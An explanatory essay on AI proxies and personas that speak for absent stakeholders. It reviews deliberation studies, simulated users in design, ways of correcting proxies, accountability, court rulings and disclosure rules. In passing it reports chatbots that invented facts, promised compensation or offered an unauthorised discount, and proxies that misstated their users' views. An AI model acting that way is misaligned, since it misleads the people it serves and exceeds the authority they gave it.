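Fulay and Roy tried their tool for voicing absent stakeholders at a live three-day student assembly on campus sustainability. The 19 delegates were undergraduates who had signed up for a paid event on a subject they already cared about, whereas most citizens' assemblies choose members by lot so that they resemble the population. The assembly had no university staff and few people who thought sustainability unimportant, so it was a good place to try a tool that supplies missing views.

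The delegates, in four groups of four or five, spent half an hour drafting questions for a panel of experts while the tool transcribed their conversations. After a facilitator explained the tool, it used GPT-4o to create three personas whose views were missing from the transcript. Each had a job, an income, political leanings and a life story, and the instructions required at least one to have little interest in sustainability. The delegates read the biographies aloud and picked one persona. The screen then showed what the group had said that this persona would disagree with and what the group had overlooked from the persona's point of view, and the delegates discussed whether to act on this feedback. The tool could also write a question for the experts from the persona's perspective.

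Afterwards the delegates rated the exercise, apparently on a seven-point scale:

| What the delegates rated | Average |
|---|---|
| It sparked discussion of missing perspectives | 6.16 |
| It was easy to use and its output was clear | 6.05 |
| It was engaging and thought-provoking | 5.83 |
| It was useful | 5.61 |
| The generated questions were useful | 5.42 |

The questions came last, although with so few delegates each average is uncertain by about 0.4 points. Delegates said the questions were too general or were already covered by their own list. The developers were partly responsible, because they had told the model to keep the questions "relatively general".

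Most of the generated questions never reached the expert panel, but a few did in altered form. Several personas owned small local businesses, and one asked how the university could help such firms become greener "without imposing additional costs". One group later asked the experts about sustainable practices that smaller institutions could afford. Another group asked how the university's policies might affect nearby businesses and how to work with those businesses.

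The delegates also rated their empathy for people with different views on sustainability, before the assembly and after the session. The average rose from 5.47 to 6.11. Fulay and Roy had no control group, and the delegates had spent the rest of the day talking to one another, so the tool may have contributed little to the rise. The delegates may also have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for, having just finished an exercise about other people's views.

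These results don't show that the personas were accurate, because Fulay and Roy did not ask any shop owners or university staff what they thought of the personas. A plausible but false complaint could spark as much discussion as a real one. One delegate valued the persona of a facilities worker because people in that job know where a university wastes energy. But the persona had no information about this university's boilers beyond what the students had said. Facilities workers on the same campus did know about the boilers and could have been invited.

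### A person or a list of missing points

The delegate who feared that the tool would be a "poor substitute" for diverse voices suggested having it "bring up missing points" instead of presenting complete people. Other delegates liked the biographies. One said that Tony, a simulated business owner, cared about climate change but couldn't afford to act on it. A character like Tony makes an abstract cost easier to imagine.

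But the character can also distract from the point. Some delegates disagreed with personas that seemed too self-interested, and a board that dislikes Tony may dismiss a good argument because it comes from him. Fulay and Roy warn that a poorly designed persona could lower people's opinion of the views it was meant to help.

When a decision is near, a list of factual questions is a better choice than having the proxy speak as a character. In the transport meeting, a character who says "I can't afford a taxi" invites sympathy or suspicion. The question "What does a taxi from the hospital cost at three in the morning?" raises the same issue, and the board can look up the answer. A character makes more sense in a training session or at the start of a design workshop, where the aim is to get people to imagine someone else's situation.

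*NeuroDivSim* (2026) describes another alternative, a tool for designing interfaces that neurodivergent people, such as those with autism or ADHD, can use. Its language model builds an editable description of how someone might use the interface, and by design it does not speak as a neurodivergent person. Designers can change an assumption in the description and see how the same task turns out. The transport planner could similarly set the walk from the ward to the bus stop at 12 minutes, then at 20, and see which shifts would end too late for the last bus.

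### When the proxy speaks

A proxy that speaks first can narrow the discussion before people have formed their own ideas. *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026) describes researchers who practised interviews on simulated people. A theme extracted by the software helped one researcher realise that her study covered what people did before and during an online search but not afterwards. Researchers also worried that such themes would shape what they expected to hear from real interviewees. Fulay and Roy's delegates talked for half an hour before the personas appeared, which gave them time to think for themselves.

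In the simulated budget discussions that Anthis and colleagues ran, agents that spoke later or asked for specific percentages had more influence on the final budget, although exaggerating those percentages worked less well than stating them honestly. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and agents running on Mistral Large the least. A convener with several proxies should therefore run them on the same model, have them state their requests in the same form and draw the speaking order by lot.

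The planner could ask board members to write down their own points first, then add the proxy's points below and circulate the list a week before the meeting. That would leave time to phone someone at the hospital and check whether a point is true.

### When proxies talk to each other

Flechtner gives conveners reasons to be wary of letting proxies for several groups settle a matter and then taking the result to the board. In each of 1,980 simulations, five language-model agents took a survey on a topic that a real citizens' assembly had discussed, and later took it again. In two-thirds of the simulations, they debated the topic for two rounds between the surveys. Flechtner compared their answers with those of 407 members of the real assemblies.

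One measure treated each participant's survey answers as a point in space and took the average distance between pairs. The human members started 18.8 units apart and ended 17.6 apart. The agents started only about 6.5 apart and moved slightly further apart as they talked.

The other main measure, the Deliberative Reason Index, shows whether people who share reasons also share policy preferences. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate how closely their ratings of the reasons correlate, and how closely their rankings of the policies correlate. They then take the gap between the two correlations, ignoring its sign:

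index = 1 − 2 × (average gap across all pairs)

Suppose two board members' ratings of the reasons correlate at 0.7. If their policy rankings correlate at 0.6, the gap is 0.1 and the pair scores 0.8. If their policy rankings don't correlate at all, the gap is 0.7 and the score is −0.4. Two opponents with a correlation of −0.5 on both reasons and policies score a perfect 1, because a high score depends on how closely the two correlations match and doesn't require consensus.

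Discussion raised the index by about 0.10 in the human assemblies and by about 0.03 among the agents, even when the agents had detailed instructions on how to deliberate well. The agents did best on a practical question about a bridge and got worse on ethically contested ones, such as a policy on begging. Yet their conversations scored almost the same as human ones for qualities such as respect and giving reasons (2.94 against 2.98 out of 4), so a convener who read only the transcript would probably think the discussion had gone well.

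The setup helps explain the low diversity. Most groups consisted of copies of one model with identical instructions, no one to represent and the randomness setting at zero. Groups that mixed models from different companies started about 9.5 units apart. In the small pilot with value profiles drawn from real assembly members, the agents started 27.7 units apart. Instructions can therefore give agents different views, although discussion did not bring the agents in the pilot closer on policy.

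In 1,000 of the simulations run by Anthis and colleagues, each agent interviewed an invented person, and the agents then drafted a policy on governing swarms of AI agents. The drafts contained some inventive proposals, including protections for AI agents that report misconduct by other agents, modelled on laws for human whistleblowers. But every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. Agents disagreed only when the researchers had them divide a fixed budget, so that more money for one priority meant less for another.

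The agents in Anthis and colleagues' study agreed at once, and the views of Flechtner's agents never moved closer together, but the studies measured different things. Anthis and colleagues recorded whether agents accepted a shared text, while Flechtner compared the survey answers each agent gave separately. Two agents can both accept "humans should approve high-stakes actions" and still rank four policies differently. Flechtner also reports that the agents in that study rarely challenged one another's basic assumptions, which would explain both results.

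The experiment with 746 real people is also compatible with Flechtner's findings. On one satisfaction questionnaire, having an agent closed 68% of the gap between giving views to a single model and taking part in person. It closed 82% of the gap in perceived fairness, but only a little over half on the simpler ten-point rating. These numbers measure how people felt about being represented, which Flechtner did not study, and not how well the group reasoned. An agent may present one willing person's priorities acceptably even if a room full of agents is a poor replacement for people who can change each other's minds.

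Taking part in person may also change people's preferences. Their preferred budgets shifted by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion themselves and 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. The difference is small, and some of each shift may have occurred because people don't always fill in a budget the same way twice.

Flechtner lists the empty-chair project among projects that give AI output more weight than the evidence supports. Flechtner objects to treating a model as an "epistemic agent", a participant whose reasoning counts in its own right, instead of a tool that helps people reason. This objection applies only partly to the student assembly, where the personas made their points once and the delegates decided what to do with them. Flechtner accepts tools that prompt people to consider something they had missed. On this view, it is a warning sign if people start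 arguing with the program or trying to win it over. Some facilitators at the assembly wanted more interactive personas, which would make that more likely.

### Speaking for someone who is present

A night cleaner invited to the transport authority's meeting may want a program to raise her objection for her if her employer is sitting across the table. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of help with 96 Korean participants in 24 online groups. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", and the seniors could decide whether the junior received a bonus. The groups had to choose a new team leader or a contractor. The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe choice and the junior towards a bold one.

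Every group did one task without AI. For the other task, some groups had an AI agent that posted its own counterarguments at regular intervals. In the other groups, the junior could also send the agent private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The seniors knew that an AI agent was posting these messages but not that some came from the junior.

| Juniors' average ratings, out of 7 | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | AI also relayed the junior's views |
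|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The juniors felt less safe with the private channel, which was supposed to protect them. Interviews suggest this was partly because seniors ignored the agent. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Ignoring the agent's own arguments hurt nobody's feelings, but a junior whose message it had relayed knew that the seniors were ignoring her. Juniors also worried about losing ownership of their ideas. One said the agent had made an idea sound too formal, and another wondered who would be responsible if its words changed the decision.

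The study had only 24 juniors, split between the two kinds of AI support, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain. The juniors were also all playing a role, and a real employee who could lose her job might value secrecy more. Neither kind of support gave the juniors much power, since about 80% of the groups' decisions matched what the seniors preferred.

Lee and colleagues suggest letting the sender preview, edit and approve a message and choose when it appears. They also suggest requiring the group to respond to the AI's points before making a decision. It may be safest for the cleaner if the program asks a general question, such as what will happen to staff whose shifts end at three. She could then add to the discussion or stay silent, and no one would know that the question mattered to her.

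### What to tell the audience

People in both studies knew they were dealing with AI, yet they made opposite mistakes. Some students talked about an invented person as if he were real, while some seniors ignored a real person's argument because it came from an AI agent. This may be because the students had to read the biographies aloud and discuss them, whereas the seniors could let a chat message scroll past. If so, the procedure affects how much weight people give a proxy, and labeling the proxy as AI won't be enough to correct these mistakes.

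Several participants told Lee and colleagues that they might have paid more attention if the messages had seemed to come from a person. A convener should not hide the source to get that attention. If the source were hidden, the board would have no reason to check the claim, and if the message came from a persona, the board would mistake invented testimony for a real person's.

A useful disclosure helps the audience decide how much weight to give the reply. Before showing it, the planner might say, "A language model wrote these points after reading two staff surveys. We haven't tested it, and no night worker has seen them." The same disclosure should appear on every slide that quotes the reply, because people may see a slide without hearing the talk. Calling the exercise role play, as a facilitator at the assembly suggested, may also help. Fulay and Roy caution that their students knew a fair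 amount about the weaknesses of AI, so a less informed audience might need more explanation.

A stand-in for a particular person needs a more detailed label. *I Can't Join, But I Will Send My Agent* (2025), a study of AI stand-ins for colleagues who miss a meeting, points out that a stand-in may say things the absent person doesn't endorse. The cause may be the model's biases, poor data or the way someone at the meeting phrases a question. The audience should therefore be able to see which statements the absent person approved beforehand and which the stand-in improvised.

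### Votes and concessions

A persona for a group should not vote. If the transport board is split four to four and a persona opposes the cut in 60% of runs, giving it the casting vote would be like rolling a weighted die. A personal proxy may vote if the meeting's rules allow proxy votes and its user has authorized that particular vote, because it then only delivers a decision its user has made.

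Concessions need a stricter rule than ordinary comments because an audience may anchor on them. *Can You Say This for Me?* (2026) describes a program that raises points for participants in a live discussion. Its instructions let it clarify briefly when asked but require it to hand back anything that needs the group's judgement. A convener could adapt this rule for concessions. If a board member asks whether one bus at three would be enough, the program should reply that nobody has asked night workers, and offer wording for the question.

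The user of a personal proxy could set limits in advance. A tenant might let her agent accept any playground plan that keeps at least 20 parking spaces. But other people at the meeting may try to find out her limit. Some participants in the stand-in study said they would share no personal information with a stand-in, because other attendees could trick it into revealing what it knew. On a platform like *Habermolt*, where an agent takes part while its user is away, the discussion can usually wait a day, so the agent can ask its user about each new offer and she has little need to tell it her limit.

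### Simulated users in product design

Suppose the authority decides that passengers will book the night bus through an app. The designers want feedback on their first sketches, but night workers are hard to recruit, so they consider using simulated ones. Whether simulated workers are a good choice depends on what the designers want to find out.

Simulation has worked well for inspecting a design for known kinds of faults. In a heuristic evaluation, experts check an interface against general principles, for example that users should be able to undo a mistake. *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (2025) found that a language model outperformed the average human evaluator on two common apps and could do better than five evaluators. This task suits a model because the fault is on the screen, where a designer can confirm it. The paper notes that evaluating a specialised app might require knowledge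 of its users.

A proxy is also suitable for rehearsing a study. In *UXAgent* (2025), five researchers examined data from 60 simulated shoppers on a real website. They found the behaviour "not like real humans" because it was too detailed, but the data still helped them improve their plans for testing people. Researchers can fix a confusing question or a task with no clear end before they pay anyone to take part.

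Predicting what people will do is harder. In *What Would GPT Click*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 repeat 12 studies in which a total of 3,431 people had shown where they would first click on a page to complete a task. The simulated clicks fell in significantly different places from the real ones in 53% of the tasks, though a statistically significant difference can be small. Neither detailed personas nor step-by-step reasoning helped much. All three researchers work for a company that sells user testing, and OpenAI has since released newer models. Still, these were real commercial studies, and a team that relied on the simulation would not have known which results to trust.

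Simulated users can also misrepresent what matters most to people. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared answers from people and language models on how drone operators should handle personal data. People asked for deletion in 29.6% of their answers, and the models did so in 11.1%. The typical model answer covered four themes, while the typical human answer covered only one. A designer who read the simulated answers would get a longer list of concerns but rank deletion, one of the most important, too low. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), simulated users exaggerated their preferences, and the results contradicted those of the human experiment. Real people often cut a passage without rewriting anything. Even so, the simulation helped the researchers prepare the human experiment.

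Interviews give a proxy better material, but it can still get the individual wrong. *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery* (Wang and Siu, 2026) tested agents built from in-depth interviews with office workers about how they worked. It compared the agents' reactions to ideas for new AI products with the workers' own. The agents came close to the overall spread of opinion but failed to reproduce individual workers' reactions. The paper concludes that such agents may be useful for screening early concepts but can't replace research into what a particular user thinks.

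Simulated interviews become less convincing as they go on. Lewis and Sauro's *A Review of Experiments with Synthetic Users* describes work by Kapania and colleagues (2025) in which 19 researchers repeated one of their own interview projects with a language model. At first the stories resembled what real participants had told them, but after several follow-up questions the answers lacked depth and context. The researchers also objected that the method removed participants' consent and control. Across 12 peer-reviewed papers, Lewis and Sauro counted nine encouraging and 14 discouraging findings, all from models older than the current ones.

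Simulation is better used where the team can check the result itself, or where people will test it before it affects anything important. For the bus app, a model might notice that the confirmation button has no label. It probably wouldn't discover that hospital porters leave their phones in lockers until their shift ends, by which time booking for the three o'clock bus has closed. Trying more models would not solve this. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which covers 31 models in simulated airline and retail customer service, concludes that agreement among simulators cannot replace checking with people.

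### What goes into the minutes

The minutes of the first planning meeting recorded an objection from shift workers, though no shift worker had made one. *Sycamore* (2026), a study of simulated evaluators for data-visualization software, offers a way to avoid this. It recommends separating findings the model synthesised from those directly supported by interview excerpts, and treating the synthesised ones as hypotheses to test. In one case the model proposed connecting the software to other tools, an idea that agreed with published advice but that no interviewee had asked for.

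The transport board could keep its minutes in the same way:

| Point | Source | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A taxi home costs more than two hours' pay | Four of 15 interviews with hospital cleaners | Check current fares |
| The depot stop is badly lit | The proxy, then confirmed by a porter at the meeting | Inspect the stop |
| Some staff would quit if the bus stopped at one | The proxy only | Ask 20 night workers before the vote |

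The authority should also keep the full exchange, including the questions, the model's name and any earlier runs. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) adds that anyone reporting synthetic research should document how they built the personas, the level of validity they aimed for and what they claim about subgroups. A reader could then see, for instance, that the proxy drew on surveys of nurses and that nobody had checked how well it represented cleaners.

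Sources are even easier to lose in a policy draft than in minutes. A planner pastes the proxy's third point into a briefing, a colleague shortens it to "staff may leave", and a later version reads "stakeholders have warned of resignations". To prevent this, the planner can mark every sentence that rests only on the proxy and keep the mark through each revision. If no night worker has confirmed the point by the final draft, the authority should delete it or present it as its own guess.

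## Correcting the proxy and answering for what it said

Marking the sentences that came from a proxy helps a night worker find them, but she may still have no way to change them. Suppose she reads in the minutes that some staff would quit if the bus stopped running at one, and she knows that her colleagues would ask for day shifts instead. To hold the proxy to account, she needs to know that it spoke, see its exact words, and be able to correct or withdraw them. Her correction also has to reach the board while the board can still act on it, because a correction that arrives after the vote may change the minutes but not the decision about the bus.

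### How Habermolt works

A personal proxy is the easiest kind to correct because it has one user who can check its work. *Habermolt* describes a public platform built around such checks. Each agent first chats with its user and saves what it learns about her values as free text, which it uses in every discussion it joins. It looks for new discussions as often as she chooses, joins those where it judges that it has enough information about her, and writes a short opinion in each without consulting her. She can also send it to a particular discussion, in which case it interviews her about the topic first.

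Each discussion is supposed to produce one statement that the group can share. Agents read all the opinions, propose statements and rank every proposal. The platform picks a winner by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the statements two at a time. A statement that beats each of the others wins. If none does because, for example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares the strength of these chains of victories. When an agent adds a statement later, the platform recalculates the winner, placing the new statement in the middle of everyone else's ranking until their agents reconsider.

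The winning statements tend to be vague. Two language models acting as judges gave them average scores of 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on, but rated them as more representative of the agents' users than statements produced by nine other methods. A user can hardly object to "AI systems should be transparent", even if she would hate the regulation that someone later bases on it.

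She can edit the memory, the opinion, the ranking and any statement her agent wrote, and the platform updates the result immediately. Because she is away when the agent speaks, the platform also sends her a weekly email. A language model compares each action she has not reviewed with the agent's memory of her and scores the risk that it misrepresents her. The riskiest action goes at the top of the email, with a link to the page where she can change it. This check can't catch errors in the memory itself. If the memory wrongly records that she opposes bike lanes, an opinion against bike lanes will match it and get a low risk score.

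By May 2026 the platform had accumulated 140 discussions, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. As an indirect test of whether agents expressed their users' own views, the developers measured how closely opinions in the same discussion resembled each other. Software turned each opinion into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists, with scores near 1 indicating close similarity:

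| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, on the platform | 0.745 | 766 |
| On the user's own separate system | 0.747 | 107 |
| After interviewing the user on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote unattended began with "Technical safety governance is". Thirty-six people writing independently would be very unlikely to choose the same opening. Opinions from the separate systems were just as alike, even though those systems presumably ran on a wider range of models. Agents with longer memories wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more similar to the rest.

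The model's own view of a topic may replace what the agent knows about its user. But there were only 33 interview opinions, and people who agree to an interview may already hold more distinctive views. The developers could separate the two explanations by having the same agents write an opinion before and after interviewing their users.

### Few users correct anything

Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the platform's own agents, only eight had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked. The platform could estimate how many opinions are wrong by picking 50 at random and asking the users whether they agree with them. If the users rejected 15, the true share would probably be between 19% and 44%, however few people had complained.

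The developers also examined 12 cases in which a user told an agent what it had got wrong. About half of the complaints followed an email that pointed users to risky opinions, so the cases don't show how often people complain unprompted. Some users softened a claim, for example by changing "essential" to "supporting". Others added a consideration that the agent had left out, and one asked for simpler language. The agents are instructed to open with a clear claim, avoid words like "however" and never present both sides. These instructions may have caused some of the problems, because an agent that follows them will sound more certain than many people are.

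Nine of the 12 cases ended with a version the user saved. In one of the other three, the user objected that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent conceded the point but kept its conclusion about world government, and the user gave up.

A correction usually updates the agent's memory, which improves its future opinions but doesn't change its old ones. If an agent has mistakenly opposed bike lanes in 20 discussions, its user has to find and edit all 20 opinions, and a more active agent would leave more to fix. The developers suggest storing the memory as separate items, each linked to the opinions it influenced, so that the user could trace an error to all 20.

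They would also ask users whether the agent was wrong or the user has changed their mind. The platform can't currently tell the difference. An error about bike lanes should be corrected wherever it occurs in the record, but a change of mind doesn't make last year's opinion a misrepresentation.

Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, write that getting people to return was at least as hard as representing them or combining their views. The two developers think people don't check an agent when a discussion has no consequences. Users might check more often if the result decided their rent, but no one has tested this on the platform. Low and Duys warn that an agent nobody revises will come to reflect the company that made its model. A convener could guard against this by suspending any agent whose user has not reviewed its work for three months. Fewer people would then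 appear to take part, but the convener would no longer count silence as approval.

### When the correction comes after the meeting

Someone who checks what their stand-in said may still be too late to correct it. *I Can't Join, But I Will Send My Agent* tested stand-ins for people who miss a meeting. The tests used virtual reality, and a researcher triggered the stand-in's prepared replies. In the first study, 15 pairs each made a decision with a stand-in for a third person. They treated its replies as real input from that person, and the replies influenced their decisions.

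In the second study, 15 other people watched a recording in the role of the absent person. They could add comments, but the recorded conversation still followed what the stand-in had said. One participant commented that they were not good at swimming, but the group "still said go to Manly beach". The fixed recording was a limitation of the prototype, and the participants were only playing a role. But a real employee would face the same problem if her colleagues acted on a decision before she saw the recording.

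The study suggests several protections against unendorsed replies, besides marking the ones the absent person has approved. The stand-in could begin with a disclaimer, keep a log and stop when someone says an agreed word. Some participants wanted their stand-in to promise a later reply if it was unsure, or to consult them before any important decision. These measures would prevent some errors and make others easier to find. So that a correction can still change the decision, the group could treat anything that depended on the stand-in as provisional for two working days and discuss it again if the absent person objected in that time.

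### Correcting a proxy for people who never signed up

Night workers have no account on the transport authority's system, so they can't log in and edit what the proxy said about them. *Habermolt* makes this criticism of simulated populations in general, whose real counterparts have no way to see, sanction or correct the system. A convener would have to supply each of these powers in another way:

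| What a Habermolt user has | What the authority could provide |
|---|---|
| She set up the agent, so she knows about it | Notices at bus stops, in staff rooms and from unions before the proxy is used |
| A page that shows what the agent said | A public log of questions and replies, in the languages that night workers read |
| A weekly email about the riskiest opinion | A paid panel of night workers who read the riskiest replies and a random selection |
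| A button to edit or withdraw an opinion | A panel with the power to pause the proxy and attach corrections |
| An immediate recalculation of the result | A rule that the board must respond to corrections before it votes |

The random selection matters because software that looks for risky replies will miss some. If one reply in 20 misrepresents night workers, a panel has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one such reply if it reads 20 at random, and about a 95% chance if it reads 60. Workers also need a way to complain that doesn't go through their employer, especially if the proxy has said something about working conditions.

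A Habermolt user has the final word on her own opinion, but no single worker can settle what the group thinks. The evidence needed for a correction should therefore depend on the claim. One worker can show with a photograph that a bus stop has moved, and one night worker who disagrees is enough to refute a claim that all night workers want the same thing. But if the proxy says that most night workers oppose booking by phone, one cleaner who likes the idea doesn't prove the proxy wrong. The authority should record her view and ask a random sample of night workers.

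If the authority already has a panel of night workers, it probably doesn't need a proxy for important questions, because it can ask the panel or use the panel's contacts to reach others. The proxy could still help with small questions that come up between meetings, as long as the panel later sees how it answered them.

### Who answers for the proxy

When the night workers' union complained about the outdated proxy, the authority and the developer each referred it to the other. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) proposes five principles for policymakers: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. The accountability principle would have given the union someone to write to, because it requires a specific person to answer for each decision that a model contributed to and does not let them pass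 that responsibility to the model.

Naming someone is of little use if that person has no power. A junior planner, for example, could apologise to the union but couldn't delay the vote. Fourie and colleagues say that accountability is possible only where people already control the tool and check what it produces. The named person should therefore be senior enough to switch the proxy off, postpone a decision and demand records from the developer.

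There is also a danger that everyone else will stop paying attention once one person's name is on the form. The international code for market research, ICC/ESOMAR (2025), deals with this by giving researchers overall responsibility while holding everyone who contributes responsible in proportion to their activities, expertise and control. For the bus proxy, that might mean the following:

| Party | What it answers for | What it needs |
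|---|---|---|
| Developer | Faults in the model and source material, and changes it did not announce | Old versions, full logs and a deadline for repairs |
| Convener | The choice to use the proxy, and every decision that relied on it | The power to stop the proxy and reopen decisions |
| User | The questions, and how the replies were chosen and reported | A record of every run, including discarded ones |
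| Community reviewers | An honest account of the replies they read | Pay, access to the log and the right to publish disagreements |

The union would then write to the authority's head of planning. She would pause the proxy, and the contract might give the developer five working days to update it. If the developer and the authority disagreed about whose fault the error was, they could settle that later without leaving the union waiting.

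Reviewers need protection from blame for the convener's choices. If two cleaners read 20 replies for a small fee, the authority can't fairly say that night workers approved the other 400. The cleaners' report should state which replies they saw and what they objected to.

### What courts have decided about chatbots

Two rulings have rejected the idea that a chatbot is a legal person, although one claimant won and the other lost. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned flights that Jake Moffatt booked after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot said that passengers could apply for a bereavement discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A page on the same website ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused a refund.

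Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages. He found it liable for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a claimant to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it negligently told them something untrue or misleading, and that they lost money by reasonably relying on it.

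The later case came before the Hangzhou Internet Court in China. Sixth Tone reports that in June 2025 a man named Liang asked an AI system about a university, and it invented a campus. When he proved it wrong, it promised him compensation and suggested that he sue. He sued the developer for nearly 10,000 yuan. The court rejected the claim because an AI system cannot make legally binding promises by itself, and the developer had not authorised it to make any on the company's behalf. According to Song and Wang, the court also found that the developer had taken reasonable care by using common methods to improve accuracy and warning users about errors. Gowling WLG reports that neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

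Even apart from the two legal systems, the difference in outcome makes some sense, because an airline can easily check what its chatbot says about its own refunds, while the developer of a general chatbot can't check every statement about every university. A proxy for one city's night workers is closer to the airline's chatbot, because its subject is narrow enough for the convener to test.

In both cases the person who sued had read the chatbot's words. Night workers are in a different position because the board relied on the proxy. A board misled by a supplier could try an argument like Moffatt's, but workers who lost their bus would struggle to show that they relied on anything the proxy said. They might do better to challenge the board's decision under their country's rules on public consultation. The Arizona court that rejected the AI likeness of Christopher Pelkey gave a similar remedy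 when it ordered a new sentencing.

A proxy may also be able to commit the people it speaks for. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, someone without permission can still bind a principal if the principal led others to believe it had given permission. McDermott Will & Emery's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) argues that similar reasoning can apply to a company's chatbot, even if a chatbot cannot technically be an agent. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a chatbot that offered a customer a discount without authority. The business cancelled the order and refunded the deposit, so the example doesn't show how a court would have ruled.

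The doctrine of apparent authority could matter to someone with a personal proxy. A tenant might tell her neighbours that her agent can settle the parking dispute, but privately instruct it to insist on 20 spaces. If it accepts 15, the neighbours could argue that she has to honour the deal. Night workers, by contrast, did nothing to suggest that a planner's persona could negotiate for them. If the persona accepts a single bus at three, that should not bind them, even if the board firmly believed it was hearing their view. Apparent authority depends on what the principal did, whereas an audience can make a speaker a representative in Salkin's sense without the group's involvement.

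### Disclosure rules

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires some disclosure, has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) explains that a later amendment postponed only certain duties. One was the duty to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that developers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with it, and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

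CADE's *EU AI Act transparency obligations take effect on 2 August* summarises the main duties. Systems that talk directly to people must make clear that they are AI, and organisations that use deepfakes or publish certain AI-generated text on matters of public interest must disclose it. A planner would therefore know that she was talking to a program, and a deepfake video of a real night worker would need a label.

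Written briefings are less certain to carry an AI label. Dastra notes an exception for text that humans have reviewed and for which a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility. A transport authority could meet both conditions by having an official check and sign the briefing, so readers might never learn that a persona supplied its objections. Article 50 also gives night workers no right to correct what a proxy says about them. EU data protection law lets people correct inaccurate data about themselves, which may help someone with a digital twin but not a group represented by an invented character.

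Professional codes require more. Courtright writes in *Code in Action*, for a research industry association, that synthetic respondents are now common in product development. The American Association for Public Opinion Research amended *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) in June 2026 to cover them. Under the amended code, AI-generated responses are not research participants, and researchers must identify them, describe how they produced them, and report the number of human responses. Researchers also should not call AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey". A slide headed "Survey of 1,000 night workers" would break this rule if all the workers were simulated.

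The ICC/ESOMAR code requires researchers who use synthetic personas to tell their clients and to state how much human oversight there was. If AI or synthetic data played a significant role in published findings, researchers and clients must disclose that too. People can withdraw from the research, and researchers must then delete their data if that is feasible and doesn't compromise earlier results.

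A developer can delete one worker's interview in minutes if the proxy retrieves passages from stored interviews. If the developer instead fine-tuned the model on the interviews, removing that worker's influence may mean retraining the model. Retrieval is therefore the better choice for a convener who wants to honour withdrawals.

Both codes are meant for everyone who does this kind of research, whether or not they belong to an association, and the ICC/ESOMAR code also places duties on clients. But neither is law, and a transport authority that builds its own proxy may never have heard of them. An authority can make the rules enforceable by writing them into its contract with the supplier.

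### When a proxy has misrepresented people

Suppose the shift that used to end at three has ended at half past three since September, but the outdated proxy kept requesting a bus at three. By the time the union notices in November, the request has appeared in the minutes and a consultant's report, and the board has approved a timetable with a bus at three.

The head of planning should switch the proxy off that day, without waiting to find out whose fault the error was. She should also save the log, the source documents and the version of the model before a developer fixes the error, because the fix could destroy the evidence of what caused it. If the cause was an old staff rota, other replies that drew on it may be wrong too.

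She then has to tell everyone who received the false statement. AAPOR requires researchers to make a good-faith effort to send corrections to everyone who was shown an error, and to correct a public error in a forum as similar as possible to the original. If the authority presented the request at a public meeting, a footnote on its website would not be enough. The workers should also hear about the error, through the union and notices in the hospitals, because the authority attributed a request to them that they did not make. The notice should name the decisions that may be affected and explain how to respond.

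The authority should leave the original sentence in the minutes and put a dated correction beside it, since deleting it would hide what the board had relied on. The correction might read: "The proxy asked for a bus at three. The shift has ended at half past three since September, and the hospital union asks for a bus at 3:45." If nobody knows what the workers want, the authority should say so in the correction. The developer can then update the source material and rerun the proxy's earlier questions to see which other answers change. The proxy should stay off until it passes a new test against real workers' answers.

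Correcting the minutes doesn't change the timetable, so someone has to decide whether to reopen the vote. The authority could reopen it only if the board would have voted differently, but members may sincerely believe they would have voted the same way, and nobody can check. A fairer test would be whether the evidence supports the decision without the proxy's statement. Someone who did not take part in the vote should make that judgement. If the evidence is too weak, the board should hear from night workers and vote again.

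Reopening a decision can hurt people who had nothing to do with the error. Bus drivers may have arranged childcare around the new timetable, and the authority may have signed a contract with a bus company. These commitments are a reason to look for a small change first, such as moving the 3:00 bus to 3:45, and to consult the drivers about it. Until the change takes effect, the authority could pay for taxis for the workers who finish at 3:30.
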